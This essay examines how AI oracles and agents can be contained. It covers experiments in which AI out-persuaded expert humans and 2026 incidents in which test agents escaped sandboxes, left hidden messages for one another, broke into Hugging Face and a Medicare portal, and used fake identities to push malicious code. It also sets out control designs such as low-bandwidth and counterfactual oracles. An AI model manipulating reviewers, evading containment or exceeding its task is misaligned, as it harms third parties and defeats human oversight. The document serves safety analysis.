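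*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that measured persuasion with real AI systems and thousands of people, across 18,978 conversations. In the first three, online participants rated their agreement with a position on a UK policy issue from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI that was trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. They weren't told whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

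The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, professional canvassers and world-champion debaters. The debaters chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Most later returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

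| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems moved opinion by roughly 13 points, while the best individual debater or lay participant moved it by an estimated 9.9. Among people who opposed the position at the start, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

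In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for seven years.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can produce. It normally wrote 294 words per message, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer factual claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37.

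Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied. A reviewer who expects to notice when an oracle's case for an exception rests on invented facts may therefore miss it.

### What opinions and donations reveal about reviewers

The participants had no training, no rule to uphold and no warning that anything would try to change their minds. Changing an answer about policy had no consequences for them, and giving money to charity was one of the choices they were offered. A reviewer who connects an oracle to a network, however, breaks a rule and may have to explain it to an employer afterwards. A 13-point shift in opinion can't be converted into a probability that a reviewer will do this.

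Other differences could make reviewers easier to persuade. They may work with the same AI for months and come to depend on it, whereas the participants talked to an unfamiliar one for a quarter of an hour. Knowing that they are dealing with an AI may not make reviewers harder to persuade, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive.

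When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared too. This fading is reassuring for elections but not for containment, because a reviewer only has to stay persuaded long enough to grant the request.

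Averages also don't show how often the least resistant reviewer gives in on a bad day, which is what an operator most needs to know. Even a very low rate would matter over many conversations, as it does with missed faults. A direct test would involve training reviewers, giving them a rule, paying them for keeping it and letting an AI argue for an exception. None of the four experiments included such a test.

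### Two maintainers under pressure

Something close to that test happened by accident in July 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates new AI models, ran a cyber security exercise in which the agents had internet access. One agent, based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, went beyond its task and proposed malicious code to a real open-source project. It then used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. A maintainer acts as a reviewer, deciding which outside changes enter the software. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the maintainer refused, and the investigation found no resulting harm.

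Reuters (2026) identified the outsider who had raised the alarm as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to contribute to. He noticed the hidden malware and posted a warning on the project's page. Two accounts, both run by the agent, replied, arguing in detail that he was wrong. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him "second-guess" whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He checked with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which confirmed his suspicion, and he stood by the warning. The project's creator agreed with him and rejected the change.

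Human review worked, but it is hard to say how much of that was due to the reviewer. Reuters couldn't reach the project's creator, so nobody outside the project knows how close the creator came to accepting the code or what they would have done without the warning. Demir had no power to approve anything, yet the pressure made him doubt a correct judgement until a check outside the conversation settled the matter. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

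Later analysis has focused on the AI. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed the session from one point, Mythos 5 started the attack again in 83% of the replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Anthropic could not replay the maintainer's response, so these figures bear on how often reviewers might face such pressure but don't measure how often they would resist it.

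It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* describes an AI agent that worked through a contributor's account at Fedora, a free operating system. The account's owner said someone had compromised his credentials. The agent proposed an incorrect fix to the program that installs Fedora. When a maintainer objected, the agent kept replying with more justifications, and the maintainer eventually gave in and accepted the fix.

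Adam Williamson, of Fedora's quality assurance team, discovered the problem when he went through the account's history and found a long series of odd actions. The installer's developers reversed the change, but two related ones had already gone out in a release.

This maintainer probably didn't mean to break a rule, so the case lies between persuasion and mistaken judgement. But the maintainer raised an objection and then dropped it because the replies kept coming. That fits the experimental finding that volume persuades, although a single case can't confirm it. Williamson, by contrast, was looking at a record of what the account had done and didn't have to win an argument with it.

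### Keeping the reviewer out of the argument

Operators can limit how much an AI says to its reviewer. The simplest way is to forbid long, undirected conversations, so that the operator asks one question, the AI answers, and the exchange ends. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* also suggests resetting the AI after each run, which prevents some kinds of long-term planning. A reset would also stop the AI from using what it learned about a reviewer in earlier runs.

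The best evidence for such limits comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, who slowed the AI down and restricted it to short messages. These restrictions reduced its effect by about four points, but it still moved people by nearly ten points, about as much as the coached debaters did. The number of messages stayed almost the same, so the experiment didn't test whether ending a conversation after one answer would help more.

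Asking narrow questions also makes it harder for an AI to persuade its reviewer. An engineer who asks how many tonnes an axle will bear can disregard an appeal for network access because it doesn't answer the question. Someone else could even delete everything except the number before the engineer sees the answer, though this would also remove a truthful warning about the steering. The support for narrow questions is mostly argument, along with a finding that messages with fewer claims are less persuasive. True answers to narrow questions can still steer people, and restricting the AI to a few fixed answers slows this but doesn't prevent it.

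A firm can also give the decision to people who never talk to the AI. A reviewer the AI has persuaded may still pass on its arguments to them, but people seem to be less persuasive than the AI. In the experiments, ordinary participants moved opinion by less than 5 points, while the AI moved it by about 13. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, so this comparison holds only for people who write their own arguments. A panel that receives the AI's text in an email is effectively talking to the AI, so it is safer to send the panel the design and the test results. Nobody has measured how well such a panel resists persuasion. Yudkowsky's games didn't test this because his rules excluded committees, which he listed as a variant for other people to try.

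No single person should be able to release the AI or lift a restriction, whether through formal permission or physical access. Yudkowsky remarks that if security were lax enough, a real AI could escape by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone. If a firm requires two signatures but lets one engineer hold the password, the AI still has to persuade only that engineer.

Shared authority helps most when the AI can't approach the members separately. In one of the untested variants on Yudkowsky's page, the AI can talk secretly to each gatekeeper, and *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* warns that an oracle could exploit rivalries within an organisation. The same argument might also persuade every member, just as two reviewers can share a blind spot. After the AISI incident, *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code* (Sean Mitchell, 2026) reported that security specialists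 were warning against approval processes that rely on one person's judgement. Their advice is sensible, but it is expert opinion, and there was no comparison of one approver with several in the incident or the games.

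## Mistakes in setting up and watching the containment

Careful review of an AI's proposals doesn't help if someone has mistakenly left the AI another way out, as happened at several companies in 2026. Nobody in these cases saw an approval prompt, unlike Anthropic's testers, who approved planted dangerous commands when prompted.

### Slips, mistakes and violations

James Reason, a British psychologist who studied how people contribute to industrial accidents, distinguished three kinds of unsafe act. In a slip, a person has a sound plan but carries it out wrongly. An engineer at the construction firm might mean to block the oracle's network access but apply the setting to the computer next to it. A mistake, in Reason's sense, happens when someone does what they intended but the plan is wrong. The engineer might unplug the oracle from the internet but leave it connected to an office server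 that is online. In a violation, someone deliberately breaks the rules, often just to save time, as when a researcher turns off a monitor that keeps interrupting an experiment.

Colleagues can catch a slip by comparing the setting with the plan, but this won't reveal a mistake, because the plan itself is wrong and the setting matches it. Armstrong and colleagues argued in 2012, with good reason, that conceptual errors in designing the precautions matter more than oversights. An oversight may affect one machine on one day, but a wrong idea about what counts as isolated affects every run, even when the staff follow the procedure perfectly.

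### An exercise with a live internet connection

AI companies test how well their models can break into computers, partly to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. In a common exercise, the model has to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a machine that belongs to a fictional company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models broke into the systems of three real organisations during such exercises, which took place in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company. Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Neither company knew that the machines were actually online.

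The earliest of these incidents happened in April, but nobody noticed until late July. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic began the search on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and had found all three incidents by the next day. It notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July, although at first it could reach only two of the organisations, neither of which had detected anything.

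Anthropic blames the open connection on a "misunderstanding" with Irregular but doesn't say who misunderstood what, so the original error could have been a slip or a mistake. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. That decision is easier to classify. It was a conceptual error of the kind that worried Armstrong and colleagues.

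The company had also generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the runs had finished. The three incidents involved six of the 141,006 runs that it later searched. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six, and a sample of about 15,000 would have had an even chance. A single attempt before the first run to reach an outside website from inside the environment could have revealed the open connection.

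In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its July search had missed. They included a break-in from January 2026 that had gone unnoticed for at least six months. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had its Claude model review the 9.2 million that showed some, and found no other case as severe.

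Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training, because the models had apparently believed that everything was simulated. After a longer analysis, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. It now thinks the models were biased towards concluding that everything was simulated, despite considerable evidence against it, and that they acted recklessly. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, so the open connection is a necessary cause in both accounts. METR agreed to investigate independently, but until it reports, the rest of the explanation comes only from Anthropic.

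### One supplier, several labs

By 7 August, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed break-ins during tests with Irregular, according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Irregular told Semafor that there had been no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", which supports the view that people had left access open.

OpenAI made the same false assumption as Anthropic. It told its model that there was no internet access, but the environment was online. The fictional target also happened to share its name with a real website, as in one of Anthropic's incidents. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* quotes a spokesperson who called Meta's case the "exact same evaluation-environment issue", and adds that Irregular also lists Google as a customer. When competing labs use the same supplier, an error there can affect all of them.

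Irregular has said that its customers' disclosures all stem from one underlying issue in one evaluation scenario, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. That seems to conflict with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different fictional scenario, though both could be true if the scenarios shared a faulty set-up. The Record reports that what Irregular called the key findings of its own investigation added nothing to the earlier disclosures and did not include a total number of incidents. The open connection is well established, since the labs describe it in similar terms, but its cause is still unclear.

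### The warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's largest incident began in its test environment. The agents there couldn't connect to the internet directly, but they could get software packages from an internal server, and OpenAI assumed this arrangement kept them isolated. The agents got out through flaws in the server that nobody knew about. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

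The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that its staff had several chances to notice the problem earlier.

| Date in 2026 | What people saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team noticed agents leaving each other messages on the server and getting forbidden internet access | The messages continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alarm about agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced it to an evaluation and advised that the run need not stop |
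| 5 July | The server had failed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server, and evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alarm about unusual activity on the server | OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July |

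Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). This was nine days after the attack began and 23 days after the first alarm.

The alarm on 27 June worked, and the staff who responded correctly identified where the activity came from but misjudged what it meant. OpenAI doesn't explain their reasoning. The activity may have seemed normal because an exercise in breaking into computers is supposed to look like an attack.

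The July repair rested on another wrong judgement. Responders closed the weaknesses they had found, but agents reached the internet again by another route within about a day of the restart. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know about the message board or understand its significance at the time. One of its teams had seen the messages in May and the on-call staff had seen them in June, but the people who decided how to repair the server didn't have this information.

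OpenAI acknowledges that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is harsher, saying that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) also finds significant gaps in monitoring and governance. These criticisms seem fair, but they rely on OpenAI's own report, so they don't independently confirm the facts. METR and Redwood Research, another independent group, examined the agents' behaviour, but according to Fortune (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, which excludes the decision on 27 June.

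### Twelve weeks before Australia was told

After people find an incident, they must still decide whom to tell. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. The breach happened early on 19 June in Canberra, when it was still 18 June in universal time. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, gave the date as 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

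Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and messages the government released on 23 November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, during a search of old runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 29 days later and nearly twelve weeks after the break-in. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

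The documents establish these dates, but the reason given for the delay is OpenAI's own. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He called the response "not good enough" and said sharing partial information would have been better.

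The agency's progress suggests that he is right. Its staff began to validate the report on Monday 14 September and confirmed the weakness the next day. They evidently didn't need a month of OpenAI's analysis to get started, and anyone else could have exploited the weakness in the meantime. Anthropic had told its victims within three days of finding the first three incidents.

If Kwon's account is accurate, the delay was a mistake in Reason's sense, because OpenAI's staff carried out their plan as intended, but the plan was wrong. Waiting for certainty is sensible when a false report would do more damage than a late one. Here, the agency would have needed only a day or two to check a false report.

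Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI told the inquiry that it would welcome this. With a reporting deadline, staff would not have to decide whether they know enough to report an incident. The deadline would need a clear starting point, such as the day someone first records a suspected break-in. Otherwise, a company could postpone it by continuing to investigate. The rule could affect many cases, since Information Age reports that OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

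### Testing isolation before each run

Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the environment is sealed. A program can do much of this by trying to reach a few outside addresses and blocking the run if any of them respond. Such a test takes little effort to run, doesn't depend on a person staying alert, and would probably have caught the error at Irregular.

A simple test of the direct connection probably wouldn't have caught OpenAI's error, because that connection was blocked as planned. To find hidden routes, Anthropic recommends having the model itself look for a way out before the evaluation begins, under close supervision and without internet access. This tests the designers' idea of isolation as well as the settings. But as with the audit of an oracle's answers, 300 attempts without an escape would still be consistent with an escape rate of about 1%,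 which would mean about ten escapes in an evaluation with 1,000 runs. For this reason, Anthropic advises testers to run these trials at length.

Testing once isn't enough either, because OpenAI notes that gaps often appear through human error, or through several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks. SC Media proposes recording the exact configuration behind every run. This would let a testing company quickly identify which customers' runs had used a faulty set-up, though it wouldn't prevent the gap itself. Such a record might have spared Anthropic its search through 141,006 transcripts.

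A second barrier limits the damage when a check fails. Babcock and colleagues recommended in 2017 that developers combine several different kinds of barriers with a system that detects intrusions, so that a flaw in one wouldn't compromise the whole. Anthropic has since added a program that watches evaluations live, blocks suspicious actions, ends the task and alerts a person. Such monitors worked reliably in the company's own tests on the past incidents. One of its newer systems for reviewing transcripts afterwards would have missed the most worrying case because it accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated, so it wasn't fully independent of the AI it was checking.

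### Procedures that people will follow

Some of the new rules only change wording. Anthropic wants instructions to say that a model should not access the internet, rather than that it has no access. If someone leaves a connection open, the claim that the model has no access becomes false and may mislead it, but the instruction not to access the internet still applies.

The company also wants testers to confirm that every exercise has a solution. The 898 tasks in OpenAI's evaluation included 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from this group. These tasks could push agents towards the barriers even without a configuration error.

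A long list of rules may fail because people work around procedures. Armstrong and colleagues warned of this in 2012, and Babcock and colleagues shared the worry. The companies' reports on these incidents don't attribute any of them to a deliberate violation. This is only weak evidence that no one broke the rules deliberately, since Anthropic describes its review as a "blameless postmortem", which encourages staff to be open about errors but avoids singling anyone out.

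Anthropic describes a check that failed under pressure. By the spring of 2026, its teams were producing training environments faster than it could vet them. An automated system flagged suspicious environments and a person had to judge each flag, but reviewers dismissed some valid flags as false alarms. Whether they judged honestly or wanted to clear the queue, requiring a person to look at every flag didn't ensure that they looked properly. Anthropic stopped changes to these environments for about a month and flagged problems in more than 10% of them.

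People have less reason to bypass a safeguard that takes little effort to use. Babcock and colleagues proposed light, medium and heavy containment, so that a harmless experiment wouldn't need the most burdensome kind. Safe defaults also help with slips. Anthropic is building controls that prevent its employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. Neither approach helps when the designers have misjudged which experiments are harmless.

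### Who must stop a run

At OpenAI, a monitoring system now pages staff at any hour after a severe alarm, and they may end the experiment. If they can't show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds.

The rule makes sense when a missed attack does far more harm than a needless pause. Suppose a needless pause wastes one day of work and a missed attack does as much harm as losing 200 days. Pausing is then worthwhile if the chance of a real attack is above 1 in 200. Few people could rule out an attack with that much certainty in half an hour, so they should usually pause.

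OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But staff had already received an alarm two weeks before the break-in, and the run continued, so the duty to pause is probably the more important change. That duty depends on what counts as a false alarm. On 27 June the staff found that the suspicious activity came from a legitimate evaluation, and someone in a hurry could call that a false alarm today. OpenAI is still writing the list of behaviours that require escalation.

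Frequent false alarms would also weaken the rule, since ten a day, at half an hour each, would take five hours of someone's time. Someone must also have authority to approve a restart, because the restart on 7 July did as much harm as the decision not to stop. OpenAI says it will clarify who decides whether to stop and whether to restart.

### Watching from outside

Companies can't count on the victims to notice. Hugging Face did, but the two organisations that Anthropic first reached had not, and Kwon agreed that the Medicare break-in might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. Independent evaluators could catch some of what victims miss if they see enough.

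Outside reviewers' access varies. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, was based entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, although it removed none. A few days earlier, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) had reported a much broader arrangement that lets METR's researchers examine internal systems much as employees can. This should make it easier to check a company's explanation against its records.

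Such access remains voluntary, and the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders can examine and publish, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In a short trial at OpenAI, METR and Redwood found weaknesses in the company's monitoring but hadn't verified the repairs when they announced their findings, The Straits Times reported in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

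## Limiting the AI to a few permitted answers

A reviewer can miss a fault in a complicated design, or give in to a good argument, partly because the AI can write anything. Operators can instead decide in advance which outputs may leave the containment and have a simple program discard everything else. If every permitted output is harmless to read, the reviewer no longer has to notice that something is wrong with it. People still decide what to do with the answer, but much of their work comes earlier, when they choose the question and list the possible answers.

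*Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* suggests an oracle that can answer only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which would leave it unable to argue for a network connection.

### How much three answers can carry

A bit is the information needed to settle a choice between two equally likely options. An answer chosen from n options carries at most log₂ n bits, or about 1.6 bits for three options. A thousand three-option answers therefore carry at most 1,585 bits. Claude Shannon estimated that English text carries roughly one bit per letter once its predictable parts are removed, so 1,585 bits correspond to a little under 300 words. The AI in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments wrote about that much in a single message.

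The real risk is lower than this ceiling suggests, because the oracle would have to choose its answers to encode a hidden message instead of to be true, and somebody would have to collect and decode them. But the risk grows with the number of answers and the number of choices in each. A probability given to three figures has about 1,000 possible values, so it can carry about ten bits, roughly as much as six of the three-way answers. The extra detail may still be worth allowing, because the operators then need fewer follow-up questions.

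The count must also include everything else the AI controls. If it could choose which second of a minute to answer in, the delay would carry nearly six bits of information, more than three times as much as the answer. A program that releases every answer at a fixed time prevents this.

Capping the number of bits in an AI's answer limits what it can write, but not what people do after reading it. If an AI answers "yes" when asked whether a dam is about to fail, people could evacuate a whole town.

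### The low-bandwidth oracle

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) works out what else such a design needs, starting from a deliberately pessimistic model. The oracle answers a question by choosing one of the outputs o₁ to oₙ or one further output, e. Most outputs end the exchange, but e eventually leads people to release the oracle, which then gets the highest possible reward. Every other output earns strictly less, so an oracle clever enough to find e will choose it, however good the other answers are. Nobody knows whether such a message exists for real people, but a design that is safe under this assumption should also be safe with a weaker AI.

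A low-bandwidth oracle can only choose from a short, fixed list of answers, which the operators write to exclude harmful ones. It can't give an answer they left out, even if it prefers that answer. For more general answers, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest harmful message and allowing any message shorter than that. They offer no method for estimating this length, so a list that people have read item by item is easier to trust.

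The oracle's reward must also be limited to one episode, which runs from the question to when the operators score the answer. An oracle that maximized its reward over many questions could give a series of answers that are each harmless but together spell out e.

Splitting one question between two oracles creates the same danger. Suppose the operators trust any five-bit message, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. Since 32 × 32 = 1,024, they could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. Each oracle's list contains 32 harmless entries, but nobody has checked the 1,024 combinations, one of which might work as e. If the operators can't score the first half until they have the second, neither oracle has been rewarded when people read the combined message. Each oracle could then gain by supplying its half of e.

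The solution is to finish with one oracle before starting the next. Suppose a bulldozer has 1,024 hydraulic joints in 32 sections, and one joint is leaking. An oracle names a section, an engineer confirms the leak with a pressure test, and the operators reward the oracle and shut it down. The operators start a second oracle only after this, and it names one of the 32 joints in that section. The first oracle has nothing to gain from a later escape, so it has no reason to waste its answer on half a message. This works because the engineer can test each part of the answer separately, whereas no one could test half of an economic plan.

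### When an answer changes the outcome

The list says what the oracle may answer, and the reward tells it what counts as a good answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking which company's shares will do best over the next week. If r(o) is the chosen company's actual rank at the end of the week and |L| is the number of companies, the reward is:

R(o) = (|L| − r(o)) / (|L| − 1)

With ten companies, the oracle earns 1 for naming the best performer, 8/9 for the second best and 0 for the worst. But investors who hear the answer may buy that company's shares and push up the price, so the oracle can help make its prediction come true.

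Armstrong and O'Rourke call a question top answer preserving if reading the answer doesn't change which answer is best. If ∅ stands for a blank answer and E for an expected value, the condition is:

argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′))

Here, argmax means the option o′ in L with the highest expected reward. The left side is the answer that would have been best if the oracle had stayed silent, and the right side is the best answer when people know what it said.

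Suppose three companies would gain 5%, 3% and 1% if the oracle named none of them, and being named adds one percentage point. Naming the second company raises its gain to 4%, still less than 5%, so the first company remains the best answer. If being named adds ten points, whichever company the oracle names will gain the most. All three answers then earn the full reward, and the oracle's answer determines the winner instead of predicting it.

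For some questions, there is no obvious way to score the answer. If an oracle recommends one research project from a list and the operators fund it, they can't tell from the project's success alone whether another would have done better. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project picked at random from the list and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does. Since both projects get money, the difference between them reflects the oracle's choice more than the benefits of funding.

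The people who compare the projects may use their own judgement, so nobody has to define success in advance. But this reintroduces human error, and the reviewers should preferably not know which project the oracle chose. A single comparison is also a weak test, because an oracle that chose at random would win half the time, and the second-best of ten projects would beat a randomly chosen alternative eight times out of nine.

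### Rewarding only the answers that nobody reads

A counterfactual oracle may give long answers because its safety depends on its incentives rather than on a list of permitted answers. It earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer, an event Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. On most questions, the oracle gets a reward of zero and is switched off before people read its answer. Perhaps once in a hundred questions, the system hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic scorer later compares it with what happened and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

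If F is the quantity that the operators asked about, o is the oracle's answer, and S is the score for accuracy, the reward is:

R = I_E S(F, o)

The term I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. If erasures have probability q, the expected reward is q times the expected score when nobody reads the answer, plus (1 − q) × 0, which is zero whatever answer the oracle gives.

Suppose the oracle outputs e, an answer meant to persuade people to release it. If people read e, the oracle's reward is zero whether or not they release it. If the system erases e, nobody can act on it, and the scorer treats it as a bad forecast. Manipulation therefore gains the oracle nothing when people read the answer and lowers its reward when the system erases it.

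For an honest forecast to score best on average, S has to be a proper scoring rule, which has its highest expected value when the forecast o equals the true expected value of F. A common choice is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². The expected squared error is the variance of F plus the square of the difference between o and the mean of F. When nobody reads o, the oracle can't influence F, so it maximizes its expected score by setting o to the mean of F.

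This protection depends on people not reading erased answers. A firm that needed the answer will be tempted to look, and if the oracle predicts that someone will, it again has a reason to tailor its answer to that reader. Asking a second oracle the same question doesn't solve the problem, because the first oracle would then have to predict a world in which people act on the second one's answer. The design is meant to avoid such predictions.

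The scorer must also be able to learn the truth without anyone having seen the answer. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work, they have to try the treatment even when the answer is erased, or scoring can't train the oracle to answer well. Learning can also be slow. If one answer in a hundred is erased and scored, an oracle that needs 1,000 scored answers has to be asked about 100,000 questions.

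Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies, using a small neural network to predict their profits. If nobody saw the forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. If people did see it, a company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 if people saw a forecast of 6.

The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but not on published ones. In the experiment's formula, a company whose forecast is published earns 70% of what it would have earned otherwise, plus 60% of the forecast. A perfectly trained network would forecast 25 for the top company, which would then earn 32.5. For the company that would have earned 6, a published forecast of 10.5 would be accurate, because 70% of 6 plus 60% of 10.5 is 10.5. The counterfactual oracle isn't rewarded for finding that number,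 because it predicts what would happen if it stayed silent.

Whether this is a serious defect depends on the question. An investor who asks about profit wants the actual figure and gets the wrong one. But a firm that asks how many of its bulldozers will have steering failures wants to know how many will fail if it does nothing, so that it can prevent the failures.

The experiment illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't test the design's safety, because a network that outputs one number can't manipulate anyone. The argument also assumes that the AI pursues the reward its designers wrote down. If training has given it some other goal, the counterfactual oracle no longer protects against manipulation, while a fixed list still restricts what the AI can say.

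### Shutting the operator in with the AI

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) try to remove the incentive in a different way in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. Their boxed myopic agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with an operator, who reads short texts on a screen, types replies and gives rewards. "Myopic" means that the agent maximizes only its reward in the current episode. When the operator asks to leave, the episode ends and any remaining steps earn zero reward.

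The operator has to be in the sealed room because the operator is the AI's only route to the outside world. An operator at an ordinary desk could make a phone call during a session, and the result might increase the AI's reward. In the sealed room, the operator can't do anything outside until the door opens, and by then the AI has received all the reward it is designed to maximize. Even if it could persuade the operator to seize a factory the next day, that wouldn't increase its reward.

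The operator sits in a sealed glass box inside two concrete ones, with a near-vacuum between the layers. If the pressure rises, sensors erase the computer's memory and blow up the structure with the operator inside. Building this would be a large project, but Cohen and colleagues think a nation or a large company could easily afford it.

The room isn't quite enough, because the agent might wrongly model its reward as depending on a memory cell in the computer and not on the operator's decision. It might then trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change the cell. To prevent this, the design favours explanations of the world that need little memory during an episode. Keeping track of events outside the room takes extra memory, so the design should disfavour explanations in which those events affect the current reward.

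Cohen and colleagues prove that, under this assumption about memory and others, the agent will probably end up with no incentive to seek power outside the room and will earn at least as much reward as a human mentor. The memory assumption has only preliminary support. In ten simulated control tasks, successful programs for larger environments tended to use larger neural networks, but Cohen and colleagues don't claim that this settles the matter.

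The proof covers only what happens in the long run, and the arguments about the period before that are informal. Nobody can run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021), a later version of the work, reaches the same result and still describes the agent as impractical.

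Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that even a working version would aim for answers that convince the operator, whether or not those answers are correct. They say the operator is there to score tasks that no program can score, not as a safety measure.

They don't consider deception dangerous in this setting, because operators who discover a bad answer can learn from it and ask the agent to argue against the next proposal. That is reasonable if the main worry is an AI that seeks power. But an operator could still carry a bulldozer design with faulty steering out of the room, which could endanger the people who drive the machine.

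### Choosing questions that are safe to ask

Restricting the answers makes the choice of question more important. The firm could ask how to improve its axle, or it could ask which of four steels will last longest in this axle under a twelve-tonne load. The second question is specific enough that the engineers can write down beforehand what they will do after each possible answer. If one of those actions worries them, they can take that steel off the list.

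The engineers should also be able to understand every option and check the answer without the AI's help. They know how each of the four steels behaves, and they can compare them using a machine that loads an axle thousands of times.

Finally, it helps if people can reverse the decision. The firm can test the recommended steel in one prototype before using it in 5,000 machines. If an axle costs $2,000, a wrong answer then wastes $2,000 instead of $10 million, so the firm can tolerate an oracle that is wrong fairly often. Going from one machine to ten and then to the whole fleet splits one large decision into smaller ones, and each step can reveal a mistake.

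A decision is reversible only if somebody notices the problem in time. An engineer can restore an old software setting in a minute, but that doesn't help if the new one fails unnoticed for a year. Some steps, such as sending confidential data to a stranger or releasing a microbe, can't be undone even when the mistake is obvious. Limiting the AI to a few permitted answers offers little protection in those cases, because a single wrong "yes" is enough to cause the harm.

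### From designing a drug to choosing one

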